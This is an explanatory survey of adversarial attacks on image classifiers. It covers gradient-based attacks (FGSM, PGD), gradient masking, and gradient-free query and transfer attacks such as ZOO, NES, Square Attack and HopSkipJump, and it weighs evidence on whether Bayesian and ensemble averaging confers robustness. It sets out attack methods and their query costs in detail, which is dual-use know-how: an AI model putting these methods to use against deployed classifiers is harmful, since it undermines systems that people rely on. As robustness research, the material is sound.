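# Does robustness to gradient-based adversarial attacks carry over to gradient-free attacks? The evidence from Bayesian and ensemble models

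## Attacks, input gradients and averaged models

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, bounded amount so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, image classification, shifting every pixel slightly in the right directions makes a neural network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly, while a person sees much the same picture. Attackers usually find those directions by computing the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the image. Some classifiers resist these attacks because they average over many networks, which makes the gradient small or uninformative. Researchers disagree about whether such classifiers also resist attacks that don't use the gradient.

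### The attacker's problem

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is the usual test bed in this literature. Each digit is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 numbers between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink), and the classifier has to pick one of ten labels. Say the image $x$ shows a 3. The attacker may add a perturbation $\eta$ under one rule: no pixel moves by more than the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, set $\epsilon = 0.1$ for MNIST, which means that a pixel with value 0.4 can end up anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. Written out, the attacker looks for

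$$\eta^* = \arg\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\eta), y)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's list of ten probabilities, $y$ is the correct label, and $\|\eta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. $L$ is the loss, the number that training pushes down. It is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A high loss is only a means, though. If the most probable label changes, $x+\eta$ is an adversarial example, and if it doesn't, the attack has failed. (Some authors compare the new label with the true one and others with the network's original prediction. For a digit that the network had right to begin with, it makes no difference.)

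In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why changing each pixel by only 0.1 can be enough to change a classifier's output. Consider a single unit that multiplies each of the 784 pixels by a weight and adds up the results, where the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1, and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1, raises the sum by $0.1 \times 784 \times m = 78.4m$. If the attacker instead picks each direction at random, most of the changes cancel. With weights of about the same size, the sum then typically moves by only $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} \times m = 2.8m$. The attack's strength therefore comes mostly from knowing which way to change each pixel, which the gradient shows.

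The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in the same paper, uses it once:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, consists of 784 derivatives, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker changes all the pixels at once, brightening those with a positive derivative by 0.1 and darkening those with a negative derivative by 0.1. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 784 derivatives in a single pass, so the attack takes very little compute. The attack is exact for a linear model such as logistic regression. For a deep network it is a guess, since the gradient at $x$ may poorly predict the loss 0.1 away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) fairly describes FGSM as designed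 for speed rather than for finding the best perturbation.

The sign function discards the size of each derivative, so a derivative of 0.000001 moves its pixel as far as a derivative of 10. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) point out that a gradient close to zero can therefore still drive an effective attack if its signs are informative, so their theory should not be read as saying that small gradients are enough to protect a model. An averaged model is protected from such attacks only if the derivatives are exactly zero or their signs are noise.

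Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the same step many times in smaller portions:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Each round computes a fresh gradient at the current image and moves every pixel by a step $\alpha$, say 0.02, in the direction that raises the loss (gradient ascent, despite the name PGD). The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then returns any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. Because PGD recomputes the gradient each round, it can follow a curved loss surface where FGSM overshoots. PGD attacks vary widely in strength, and a model that withstands 5 rounds may not withstand 40. Yuan and colleagues ran 5 rounds against their models, while *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) used 40.

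### What the attacker can see

A threat model defines an attacker's goal, permitted actions and knowledge. In the digit example, the attacker wants any wrong label and may change the input within $\epsilon$, but the attacker's knowledge varies. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, from black-box access, meaning no knowledge of the model's internals. The degree of black-box access also varies. The attacker may have a limited number of queries (requests to the model for an output), may receive probabilities or only a label, or may have the training data.

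FGSM and PGD need white-box access because they backpropagate through the target network. Gradient-free attacks never compute the target model's input gradient, and they differ in what information the attacker has.

In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's probabilities. If darkening one pixel lowers the probability of "3" from 0.92 to 0.91, the attacker learns that this change helps, and many such results together reveal a direction in which to change the image. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the winning label. The label stays "3" until some change flips it, so the earlier answers don't show how close the image was to being misclassified. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model (for example by training it on the target's answers), runs FGSM or PGD on the substitute, and submits the resulting image to the target. The gradient comes from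 the substitute rather than the target, so the attack works to the extent that different models make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues found that they often do.

An attack can be gradient-free without being black-box, because "gradient-free" describes what the attacker computes and "black-box" describes the attacker's access to the network. An attacker with full access can still ignore the gradient, and has good reason to if the gradient is useless.

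Carlini and colleagues note that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. The implication holds because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, but it requires robustness to *every* white-box attacker, including one who uses a gradient-free method. Surviving PGD is a much weaker condition, so it doesn't imply robustness to black-box attackers.

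### Models that average

An ordinary neural network has one fixed set of weights $w$. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over weights instead. The modeller starts from a prior $p(w)$, uses the likelihood $p(D|w)$ to measure how well each setting of the weights accounts for the training data $D$, and combines the two by Bayes' rule into the posterior, $p(w|D) \propto p(D|w)\,p(w)$. To classify an image, the modeller draws $n$ sets of weights from the posterior, runs the image through all $n$ networks and averages their outputs:

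$$\langle f(x, w) \rangle \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, w_i), \qquad w_i \sim p(w|D)$$

Suppose three networks sampled from a BNN assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 to a digit being a 3. The BNN's prediction is the average, 0.7. An adversarial example has to change the top label of this average, so fooling one of the $n$ sampled networks achieves little. Feng and colleagues average over 100 networks when they measure accuracy.

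Nobody can compute the posterior of a neural network exactly, and some approximations are better than others. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest. It moves through the space of possible weights, collecting samples whose distribution is guaranteed to approach the true posterior if the run is long enough. It also needs so much computation that Feng and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters. Yuan and colleagues left out CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, partly because they could not get HMC to good accuracy on it. So the models that best fit the Bayesian theory are small networks trained on easy images, and findings about them may not generalize well to larger models.

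Variational inference (VI) takes less computation. The modeller picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible. The common version, Bayes by Backprop, treats the weights as independent. If the true posterior isn't in the family, more computation won't eliminate the error. Bortolussi and colleagues add that VI tends to understate uncertainty. The sampled networks are then too similar, and their average behaves much like a single ordinary network.

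Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random units of a network. Monte Carlo dropout, which Feng and colleagues class as a particularly simple form of VI, also does this at prediction time and treats each random pattern as one draw from the posterior. This makes it easy to use on large networks, but the draws are all the same network with different units switched off.

An ordinary ensemble uses the same averaging formula as a BNN, but it has no prior or posterior. The modeller instead trains several networks separately, often changing only the random seed. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether averaging alone protects against adversarial examples. They trained twelve networks on MNIST from different seeds and attacked them at $\epsilon = 0.25$, a larger radius than in the running example. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the images designed to fool the whole ensemble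 and 87.9% of those designed to fool just one member. Any protection a BNN has would therefore have to come from which networks it averages, not from averaging itself. Bortolussi and colleagues make a similar point about bootstrap ensembles, where each member trains on a random resample of the data. In their view, the members disagree about images that resemble the data but not about the directions that lead away from it, where adversarial perturbations tend to lie.

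### Flat gradients and failed attacks

With $n$ networks there are $n$ input gradients. Their average over the posterior is the expected gradient:

$$\langle \nabla_x L(x, w) \rangle \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(x, w_i)$$

If brightening a pixel raises one network's loss at a rate of 2 and lowers another's at the same rate, the gradient averaged over the two networks is zero at that pixel, although an attacker could exploit the pixel against either network alone. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that this cancellation is complete under idealised conditions.

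There is a subtlety in what to average. Feng and colleagues insist that the attacker should take the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction, and not the average of the separate gradients. For the cross-entropy loss the two are closely related. If network $i$ gives the correct label probability $p_i$, the chain rule turns the gradient that they recommend into

$$\nabla_x L\big(\langle f \rangle, y\big) \approx \frac{\sum_i p_i \, \nabla_x L(x, w_i)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

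which is a weighted average, with more weight on the networks that are more confident in the right answer. Take the two networks above and let them give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The expected gradient is still zero. The weighted one is $(0.9 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2)/1.2 = 1$, and the attacker has a direction again. When all the networks are nearly certain of the right label the two gradients coincide, so the difference matters most where the networks disagree.

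Even when an input gradient really is zero, the loss can still rise steeply a short distance from the image. Gradient masking occurs when input gradients are zero, noisy or misleading although adversarial examples exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, but people often use the two terms interchangeably.

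Masking is easy to produce on purpose. One way is to multiply a trained classifier's logits (the raw scores that it turns into probabilities) by 1,000. The largest score stays the largest, so every image keeps its predicted label and every adversarial example still works. But the probability of the predicted label now rounds to exactly 1 on nearly every image, and for a correctly classified digit the computed gradient of the loss rounds to exactly 0. Naive versions of FGSM and PGD can't move from a point where the gradient is 0, so they fail even though the classifier is no more robust.

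That possibility affects the standard measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack. Suppose an evaluator runs PGD on 500 digits and the model gets 475 of them right, a robust accuracy of 95%. Each of the 25 errors is proven by an image that the model misclassifies, but for the other 475 digits the evaluator knows only that PGD found no such image. If a different attack then breaks 100 of those, robust accuracy drops to 75%, and it may drop again with the next attack. Robust accuracy is thus an upper bound on the share of digits that have no adversarial example within $\epsilon$.

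Testing every perturbation of an image is infeasible. If each pixel could only go up, go down or stay the same, a 784-pixel image of a digit would have $3^{784}$ variants, a number with 375 digits. Random testing is also unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) showed that tests can miss failures in practice too. Robust accuracy under their attack, which does not rely on gradient descent, was similar to that under PGD in some cases and significantly lower in others.

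Researchers disagree about whether a classifier that keeps its accuracy under FGSM and PGD because it averages over many networks also keeps it under attacks that never use its input gradient. Bortolussi and colleagues, extending the work of Carbone and colleagues, argue that Bayesian averaging removes the weakness itself, and that some robustness to gradient-free attacks comes with this. Athalye and colleagues, writing about defences in general, and Feng and colleagues, writing about BNNs, argue that a useless gradient only hides adversarial examples that a better attack will find. A third view is that the two kinds of robustness are separate properties that need separate tests. Bortolussi and colleagues come closest to stating this view when they caution that their theorem guarantees protection only against gradient-based attacks and that it is unclear whether the robustness extends to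 others.

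## How attacks without gradients work

An attacker who doesn't use the input gradient has to work out from the model's outputs which way to change each pixel. Published attacks differ in which outputs they use, how many queries they need and how far from the original image they query the model. Distance probably matters most for a model whose loss is flat near the image, because the loss can be flat within 0.001 of the image and steep at 0.05. An attacker who only queries the model at 0.001 will then learn no more than one using PGD.

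Most score-based attacks share one loop, which Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, set out as the standard form. The attacker keeps a current best image, generates a candidate within $\epsilon$ of the original, queries the model and computes the margin:

$$M(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x')$$

The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. An image of a 3 that scores 0.92 for "3" and 0.05 for "8", the next highest label, has a margin of 0.87. A candidate image replaces the current best image if its margin is lower, and the attack succeeds once the margin is negative. The attacks differ mainly in how they generate candidates. Fu and colleagues divide them into those that estimate a gradient from the scores and those that search at random.

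### ZOO: one pixel at a time

The most direct substitute for backpropagation is to measure the gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO* (short for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimisation from function values alone), brighten one pixel slightly and query the model, darken the same pixel by the same amount and query again, and divide the difference by the distance between the two probes:

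$$\hat g_i = \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $F$ is the attacker's loss, and $e_i$ is an image with a 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Chen and colleagues use $h = 0.0001$ throughout. If the loss is 2.3002 after brightening pixel $i$ by $h$ and 2.2998 after darkening it by $h$, the estimated derivative is $0.0004/0.0002 = 2$. An 8-bit image file stores grey levels about 0.004 apart, roughly forty times $h$, so the attack needs a model that accepts unrounded numbers.

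A full estimate of the gradient takes two queries per pixel, so $2 \times 784 = 1{,}568$ for an MNIST digit. For Inception-v3, a large network that classifies ImageNet photographs at 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, a single step would take 536,406. Chen and colleagues therefore pick 128 pixels at random in each iteration, estimate only those derivatives (256 queries) and update only those pixels. They allow 3,000 iterations on MNIST, or up to 768,000 queries, and they may repeat the whole run nine times to find the right balance between a small perturbation and a successful one.

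Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran ZOO's published code on MNIST in *GenAttack*, and it took a median of 2,118,222 queries per successful attack. This somewhat overstates how many queries ZOO needs to find an adversarial example, because it keeps shrinking the perturbation after finding the first one, but the number needed is still large.

ZOO compares the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the raw probabilities. Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one label, and taking logarithms makes changes in the small remainder easier to detect. For a single network, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. ZOO can therefore measure a slope even when the correct label's probability has rounded to 1, as long as the runner-up's has not rounded to 0.

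None of this helps where the slope is zero, because ZOO approximates the same derivative that backpropagation computes exactly. If the slopes of a BNN's sampled networks cancel at a pixel, ZOO's two queries return the same number, and its estimate of zero is correct. Yuan and colleagues name this as a likely limitation of ZOO on BNNs. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) likewise counts attacks based on finite differences among those that gradient masking affects.

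### NES and SPSA: random directions

Estimating 784 derivatives separately is wasteful if the attacker only wants a direction that helps. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, move all the pixels at once. They draw a random image $u$ of Gaussian noise, query the model at $x + \sigma u$ and at $x - \sigma u$, and use the difference as the weight of that direction:

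$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x - \sigma u_i)\big)\, u_i$$

The method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES). Directions that raise $F$ get a positive weight, directions that lower it get a negative one, and their weighted sum points roughly uphill. The attacker then uses this estimate in PGD in place of the true gradient. Ilyas and colleagues use 50 queries per estimate, or 25 pairs, which gives a crude estimate. For a 784-pixel digit, the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient would be around 0.18. But PGD takes many steps, and the errors largely cancel while the signal adds up. Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks, which must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance and are therefore harder than causing just any error. On Inception-v3 with $\epsilon = 0.05$, they succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median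 of 11,550 queries. That is enough for 231 gradient estimates, and less than a fortieth of the queries that one full estimate would take by ZOO's formula.

Strictly speaking, NES doesn't estimate the gradient of $F$ at $x$. It estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of $F$, the average over a cloud of points around $x$. The reason is a short piece of calculus. With $\delta$ standing for Gaussian noise,

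$$\nabla_x \,\mathbb{E}\big[F(x + \sigma\delta)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[F(x + \sigma\delta)\,\delta\big]$$

Moving $x$ moves the whole cloud. The cloud's density is a bell curve with a known derivative, so the attacker can differentiate the density instead of $F$. The right-hand side therefore uses only the values of $F$, even if $F$ has steps, kinks or flat stretches.

Whether smoothing helps an attacker escape a plateau depends on $\sigma$. For example, a loss with a single input might stay at 0 until the input has increased by 0.05, then jump to 1. The true gradient at the starting point is 0. With $\sigma = 0.05$, about one probe in six lands beyond the jump, and the smoothed gradient is 4.8, which is large enough for the attacker to follow. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the value that Ilyas and colleagues chose for ImageNet, the jump is fifty standard deviations away and no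 probe will reach it. So NES as published is nearly as local as ZOO, and it should fail in much the same way on a model that really is flat around the image. An attacker can raise $\sigma$, but then gets a noisier estimate of a blurrier loss.

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an older optimisation method that attackers have adopted, uses random signs instead of Gaussian noise. The attacker moves every pixel by $+c$ or $-c$ at random, queries the model, then queries it again with every move reversed. Each pixel's estimate is the difference between the two losses divided by $2c$, multiplied by the sign of that pixel's first move. Two queries therefore give a very noisy estimate for all 784 pixels. On average, the estimate for a given pixel equals ZOO's difference quotient with step $c$, averaged over random moves of $\pm c$ in all the other pixels. SPSA therefore also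 smooths the loss, with $c$ in the role of $\sigma$.

### Square Attack: keep what works

Random search doesn't use the gradient. The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the margin falls, and otherwise undoes it. In 784 dimensions, this would be slow with small independent changes to each pixel, because most of them cancel. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid this problem by trying a different kind of change.

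The attack starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each randomly set to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. In each later iteration, it picks a square at a random position and sets every pixel inside to its original value plus $\epsilon$, or every pixel to its original value minus $\epsilon$ (in a colour image, each colour channel gets its own sign). It then queries the model once to decide whether to keep the square. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient method reduces its step size. On MNIST, the first squares are 25 pixels wide, nearly the whole digit, and the last are 2 pixels wide.

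From the first query on, the attack therefore changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, except where that would take the pixel below 0 or above 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a pixel that starts at 0.4 is always at 0.3 or 0.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose these extreme values because successful perturbations usually lie there. They chose squares because convolutional networks process images through small square filters, and for a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares of uniform sign, compared with 401 for scattered pixels with independent signs.

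At $\epsilon = 0.05$, with any wrong label counted as a success, the attack needed an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. These averages cover only successful attacks, but the failure rate was at most 0.3%. The median on VGG-16 was 1, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the successfully attacked images. Bandits, a successor to NES that reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels, averaged 957, 727 and 394 queries on the same three networks.

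Andriushchenko and colleagues state that their attack is unaffected by gradient masking because it uses no local gradient information. This is true for a model that is flat only near the image. But the attack still compares scores, so it can fail if the margin rounds to exactly 1 over nearly the whole permitted range, as can happen when someone multiplies the logits by 1,000 and returns only probabilities. Almost every comparison is then a tie, and the search becomes little more than guessing. Their convergence proof shows that, on a smooth loss, a variant of the attack reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. On a masked model the original image already meets that condition, so the case for random search on flat models has to come from experiments.

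### GenAttack: selection and crossover

Alzantot and colleagues also search without a gradient, but they keep several candidates at a time and recombine them. Their attack is targeted and runs as follows:

1. Make a population of six copies of the image, each with random noise between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ on every pixel.
2. Query the model once per copy and compute its fitness, the log-probability of the target label minus the logarithm of all the other labels' probabilities added together.
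3. If the fittest copy already gets the target label, stop. If not, carry it over unchanged, so that the best result so far is never lost.
4. For each of the other five places, draw two parents, with fitter copies more likely to be drawn, and build a child that takes every pixel from one parent or the other (crossover).
5. Give each pixel of the child a 5% chance of fresh noise (mutation), return any pixel that has left the permitted range to its edge, and go back to step 2.

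At $\epsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST, the attack succeeded on all 1,000 test digits with a median of 996 queries, or roughly 170 generations. A larger population needs fewer generations but more queries in each. Alzantot and colleagues tuned the population size on 20 images and found that six was a good compromise.

On ImageNet the plain algorithm took 97,493 queries. This fell to 11,081 when the algorithm evolved a coarse noise pattern, enlarged it to the size of the image and adjusted its mutation settings during the run. The paper claims this is 25% fewer queries than NES, based on a count of 14,737 for NES. Ilyas and colleagues report 11,550 for NES in their own paper, which would make the two attacks about equal.

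Yuan and colleagues adapted the method to BNNs. Each pixel's perturbation in the first generation is exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, as in Square Attack. The fitter candidate in each pair becomes a parent. Crossover cuts two parents along a row or column and swaps the parts, and mutation flips the sign of a single pixel's perturbation. The fitness is minus the logarithm of the averaged probability of the correct label, so the attack can succeed with any wrong label.

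### Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump: labels only

Images close to a correctly classified digit all get the same label, so decision-based attackers start farther away. In Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced, the attacker starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, however little it resembles the original. As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, the attacker then alternates between moving along the decision boundary, so that the label stays wrong, and moving towards the original. The perturbation starts very large and shrinks, and the attack succeeds if the perturbation falls below $\epsilon$. Alzantot and colleagues put the average number of queries at about 72 times what their own attack needs on an undefended ImageNet model, which would be around 800,000.

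Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries needed by choosing the direction of movement better. As *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes it, the attacker adds random noise to the digit until the label changes, then runs a binary search along the line between the noisy image and the original to find the boundary. If the two images are 0.5 apart, nine queries locate the boundary to within 0.001. At that point a small random change is about as likely to give the right label as a wrong one, so the attacker can learn from the labels. The attacker queries a batch of such changes, adds up those that gave a wrong label and subtracts those that gave the right one. The result approximates the direction that leads most directly across the boundary. A step that way moves the image further into the misclassified region, and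 another binary search from there ends closer to the original. With equal numbers of queries, HopSkipJump did better than Boundary Attack against several defended MNIST models.

HopSkipJump estimates a gradient at the decision boundary, not at the original image. Even if a BNN's input gradient vanishes at the original image, its predicted label still changes across the boundary, and the attack bases its estimate on that change. Because the attack uses only labels, multiplying the logits by 1,000 doesn't affect it.

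Ilyas and colleagues built a different label-only attack, which starts from an image of the target class. To replace the missing probability, they add random noise of at most 0.001 per pixel to 50 copies of the current image and count how many the model still assigns to the target class. NES then uses this count as its score. Each gradient estimate takes $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ queries, and the median attack took 2.7 million, over 200 times as many as with full scores.

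### Substitute models

The remaining approach searches for adversarial images on a substitute network instead of on the target. Papernot and colleagues (2017) query the target to label a small set of images, train the substitute on those labels, and use its gradients to make new images that shift its output. They then query the target to label the new images, retrain the substitute, and repeat. They use the finished substitute for a transfer attack.

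Chen and colleagues used this method as the baseline for ZOO, with 150 starting images and five rounds. Each round at most doubles the set, so training took at most 4,800 queries. Further adversarial examples need no queries, but they often fail to fool the target. On MNIST, FGSM on the substitute fooled the target on 40.6% of images, compared with 100% for ZOO, and its success rate fell to 7.5% when the target had to output a label chosen in advance. The test conditions favoured the substitute method, because the substitute had the same architecture as the target and FGSM used a perturbation radius of 0.4.

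To attack a BNN this way, Yuan and colleagues label the whole training set with the BNN's averaged predictions and train one ordinary network on it as a substitute. They group this approach with ZOO as another approximation to the BNN's gradient. That overstates how much the attack depends on the BNN's gradient, since the substitute's gradients don't necessarily vanish when the BNN's do.

### Probe lengths and query counts

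The query counts below come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable. Targeted attacks need more queries than untargeted ones, and attacks on photographs usually need more than attacks on images of digits.

| Attack | Reads | Distance of probes | Reported queries | Relies on the target's gradient at the image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Probabilities | 0.0001, one pixel at a time | 1,568 for one full MNIST gradient; median 2,118,222 per targeted MNIST attack | Yes |
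| NES | Probabilities | Gaussian noise on all pixels, standard deviation 0.001 | 50 per estimate; median 11,550, targeted, ImageNet | Yes, slightly smoothed |
| SPSA | Probabilities | $c$ on every pixel, set by the attacker | 2 per random direction | Yes, smoothed over $c$ |
| Square Attack | Probabilities or logits | $\epsilon$ on every pixel | Average 31 to 197, untargeted, ImageNet | No |
| GenAttack | Probabilities | Up to $\epsilon$ on every pixel | Median 996, targeted, MNIST; 11,081, targeted, ImageNet | No |
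| Boundary Attack | Label | Starts far outside $\epsilon$ and moves inwards | Around 800,000, ImageNet | No |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Starts at a misclassified image and moves inwards | Thousands | No, uses the boundary's |
| Substitute model | Labels or probabilities | $\epsilon$, in the final image | Up to 4,800 for training on MNIST, then none | No, uses the substitute's |

### What averaging adds to the cost

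These counts are for single networks. A query to a BNN that averages over 100 sampled networks takes 100 forward passes, so one full ZOO estimate for a digit takes 156,800 passes. A Square Attack with a limit of 10,000 queries can use up to a million forward passes on one digit, while 40 rounds of PGD on the same model use 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes.

If the model draws new networks for every query, its answers also become noisy, which affects short probes most. Suppose the probability of "3" varies between sampled networks with a standard deviation of 0.1. An average over 100 networks then has an error of about 0.01, and the difference between two such averages has an error of about 0.014. ZOO divides that difference by 0.0002, which increases the error to about 70. For a pixel with a true slope of 1, the attacker would have to repeat both queries about 5,000 times to reduce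 the error to the size of the slope. A square that lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.85 causes a change five times the error of 0.014, so the attacker can detect it without repeating the queries.

Noise causes a different problem for label-only attacks. HopSkipJump sends most of its queries to the decision boundary, where two labels are nearly tied and a fresh draw of networks can change the predicted label. A single wrong label makes a binary search continue in the wrong half of the line.

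Attackers usually deal with noise in a model's outputs by repeating each query and averaging the results. Against a defence that randomly deletes half the pixels and reconstructs the image, Alzantot and colleagues queried every candidate 32 times and averaged the fitness. The median attack on CIFAR-10 then took $5{,}888 \times 32$ queries, about 188,000, compared with 804 for an undefended model attacked at a smaller radius. They also counted an attack as successful only if the model predicted the target label three times in a row. An attacker with full access to a BNN can remove the noise more easily by reusing the same 100 networks for every query, then checking the finished image on a fresh draw of networks.

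### Query attacks in 2026

Square Attack is still one of the leading attacks. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) test their defence against six attacks that they regard as state of the art, and single out Square Attack as very powerful. By their account, it takes a few dozen queries per image, while decision-based attacks take thousands. SignHunter, which they also describe as highly efficient, flips blocks of pixels between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ on an increasingly fine grid. It averaged between 95 and 471 queries in the ImageNet tests of Andriushchenko and colleagues. The more recent BruSLe, from 2024, may change only a few pixels but by any amount, so its query counts aren't comparable with those of the other attacks.

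The 2026 papers mostly add a new rule for accepting candidates. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both describe attackers who, after a run of failures, start accepting candidates that raise the observed loss, then later switch back. Attackers use this tactic against models built to return distorted scores.

The figure of a few dozen queries applies to ordinary networks. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked MNIST networks trained to resist adversarial examples, they allowed 20,000 queries per run and up to 50 runs per image, for a total of up to a million queries.

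## The case that Bayesian averaging removes the weakness

If a model has no adversarial examples within $\epsilon$, every attack in the last section fails on it, however many queries the attacker makes. Gal and Smith (2018) argued in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that an ideal BNN would be such a model. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues later made a narrower claim that is easier to prove: averaging over the posterior cancels the input gradient, so FGSM and PGD have no gradient to follow.

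### Uncertainty away from the data

All the networks in an ideal BNN fit the training images. Far from those images the training data don't settle the output, so one sampled network may classify an input as a 3 and another as an 8, and the averaged probabilities come out close to even. The BNN is then confident only near its training data. Gal and Smith prove that a model has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions:

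- It has the same invariances as the data. If moving a digit two pixels to the left never changes which digit it is, the move doesn't change the model's output either.
- Its uncertainty is above a fixed level everywhere except in small balls around the training images and their transformed copies.

In the proof, a prediction is confident if its probability is above 0.9. The model gives every training image probability 1 for its correct label, and its output is continuous, so each training image has a ball around it in which that probability stays above 0.9. No perturbation that stays inside the ball changes the label. Outside the balls, the model is uncertain enough that every probability is below 0.9. The model therefore classifies every input either correctly or without confidence.

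This proof uses a weaker notion of robustness than robust accuracy does. If a perturbation changes a model's prediction from a 3 with 0.95 confidence to an 8 with 0.6 confidence, the result is an error under robust accuracy, but Gal and Smith don't count it as an adversarial example because the model isn't confident in the wrong label. The proof doesn't involve gradients, so it would hold against Square Attack or HopSkipJump as much as against PGD.

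The condition on uncertainty comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they don't prove such a BNN exists. They also acknowledge that whether uncertainty rises fast enough depends on the architecture. Bortolussi and colleagues add that it is unclear how to check the condition on invariances, since this would mean comparing the network with every symmetry of the data.

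Gal and Smith tested a near-ideal case with HMC on synthetic images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. They used the momentum iterative method (MIM), a relative of PGD that had won a 2017 competition. MIM changed the label on 14% of images for the BNN and 52% for an ordinary network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, and on 32% and 97% at $\epsilon = 0.2$. Random noise of the same size changed the BNN's label on 10% and 23% of images, so the gradient added little. The BNN was less robust to this noise than the ordinary network, whose label changed on only 3% of images. The BNN was also harder to attack with MIM because each gradient came from a fresh draw from the posterior.

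Approximations that need less computation lose some of this protection. In Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Smith found "holes", regions far from the training data where the model is confident, and they built a gradient-free attack to exploit them. The attacker maps the training digits to a two-dimensional plane, lays a grid over it, queries the model's uncertainty at each grid point, and turns the confident points farthest from any training digit back into images. 76% of attempts produced a meaningless image that the model classified with a probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for a gradient-based attack. The sample was only 15 images, and none of them is a small perturbation of a real digit, so the results are weak evidence about robust accuracy. They do show that a search without gradients can find failures of an approximate posterior.

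*Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) tested the role of uncertainty on a problem with a known answer. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and the model must tell which sphere a point is on. The model was a logistic regression on the squared coordinates, sampled with slice sampling, although later papers describe it as a BNN trained with HMC. Like HMC, slice sampling approaches the exact posterior. With 1,000 training points, ordinary training gave an error rate below 0.00001 on new points, yet an attacker free to move anywhere on the sphere found a point where the model assigned a probability of 0.999 to the wrong label.

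Averaging over 1,000 posterior samples lowered the probability of the wrong label to 0.558, while averaging over a bootstrap ensemble of 1,000 models lowered it only to 0.961. Bekasov and Murray then drew a second set of models by each method and tested it on the adversarial points found for the first set. The second bootstrap ensemble still gave the wrong label a probability of 0.957, while the second set of posterior samples gave it 0.205. Part of the attack's success against the posterior average had therefore come from the particular 1,000 samples. But at 0.558 the original posterior average still predicts the wrong label, so a strict evaluator would count the original attack as a success.

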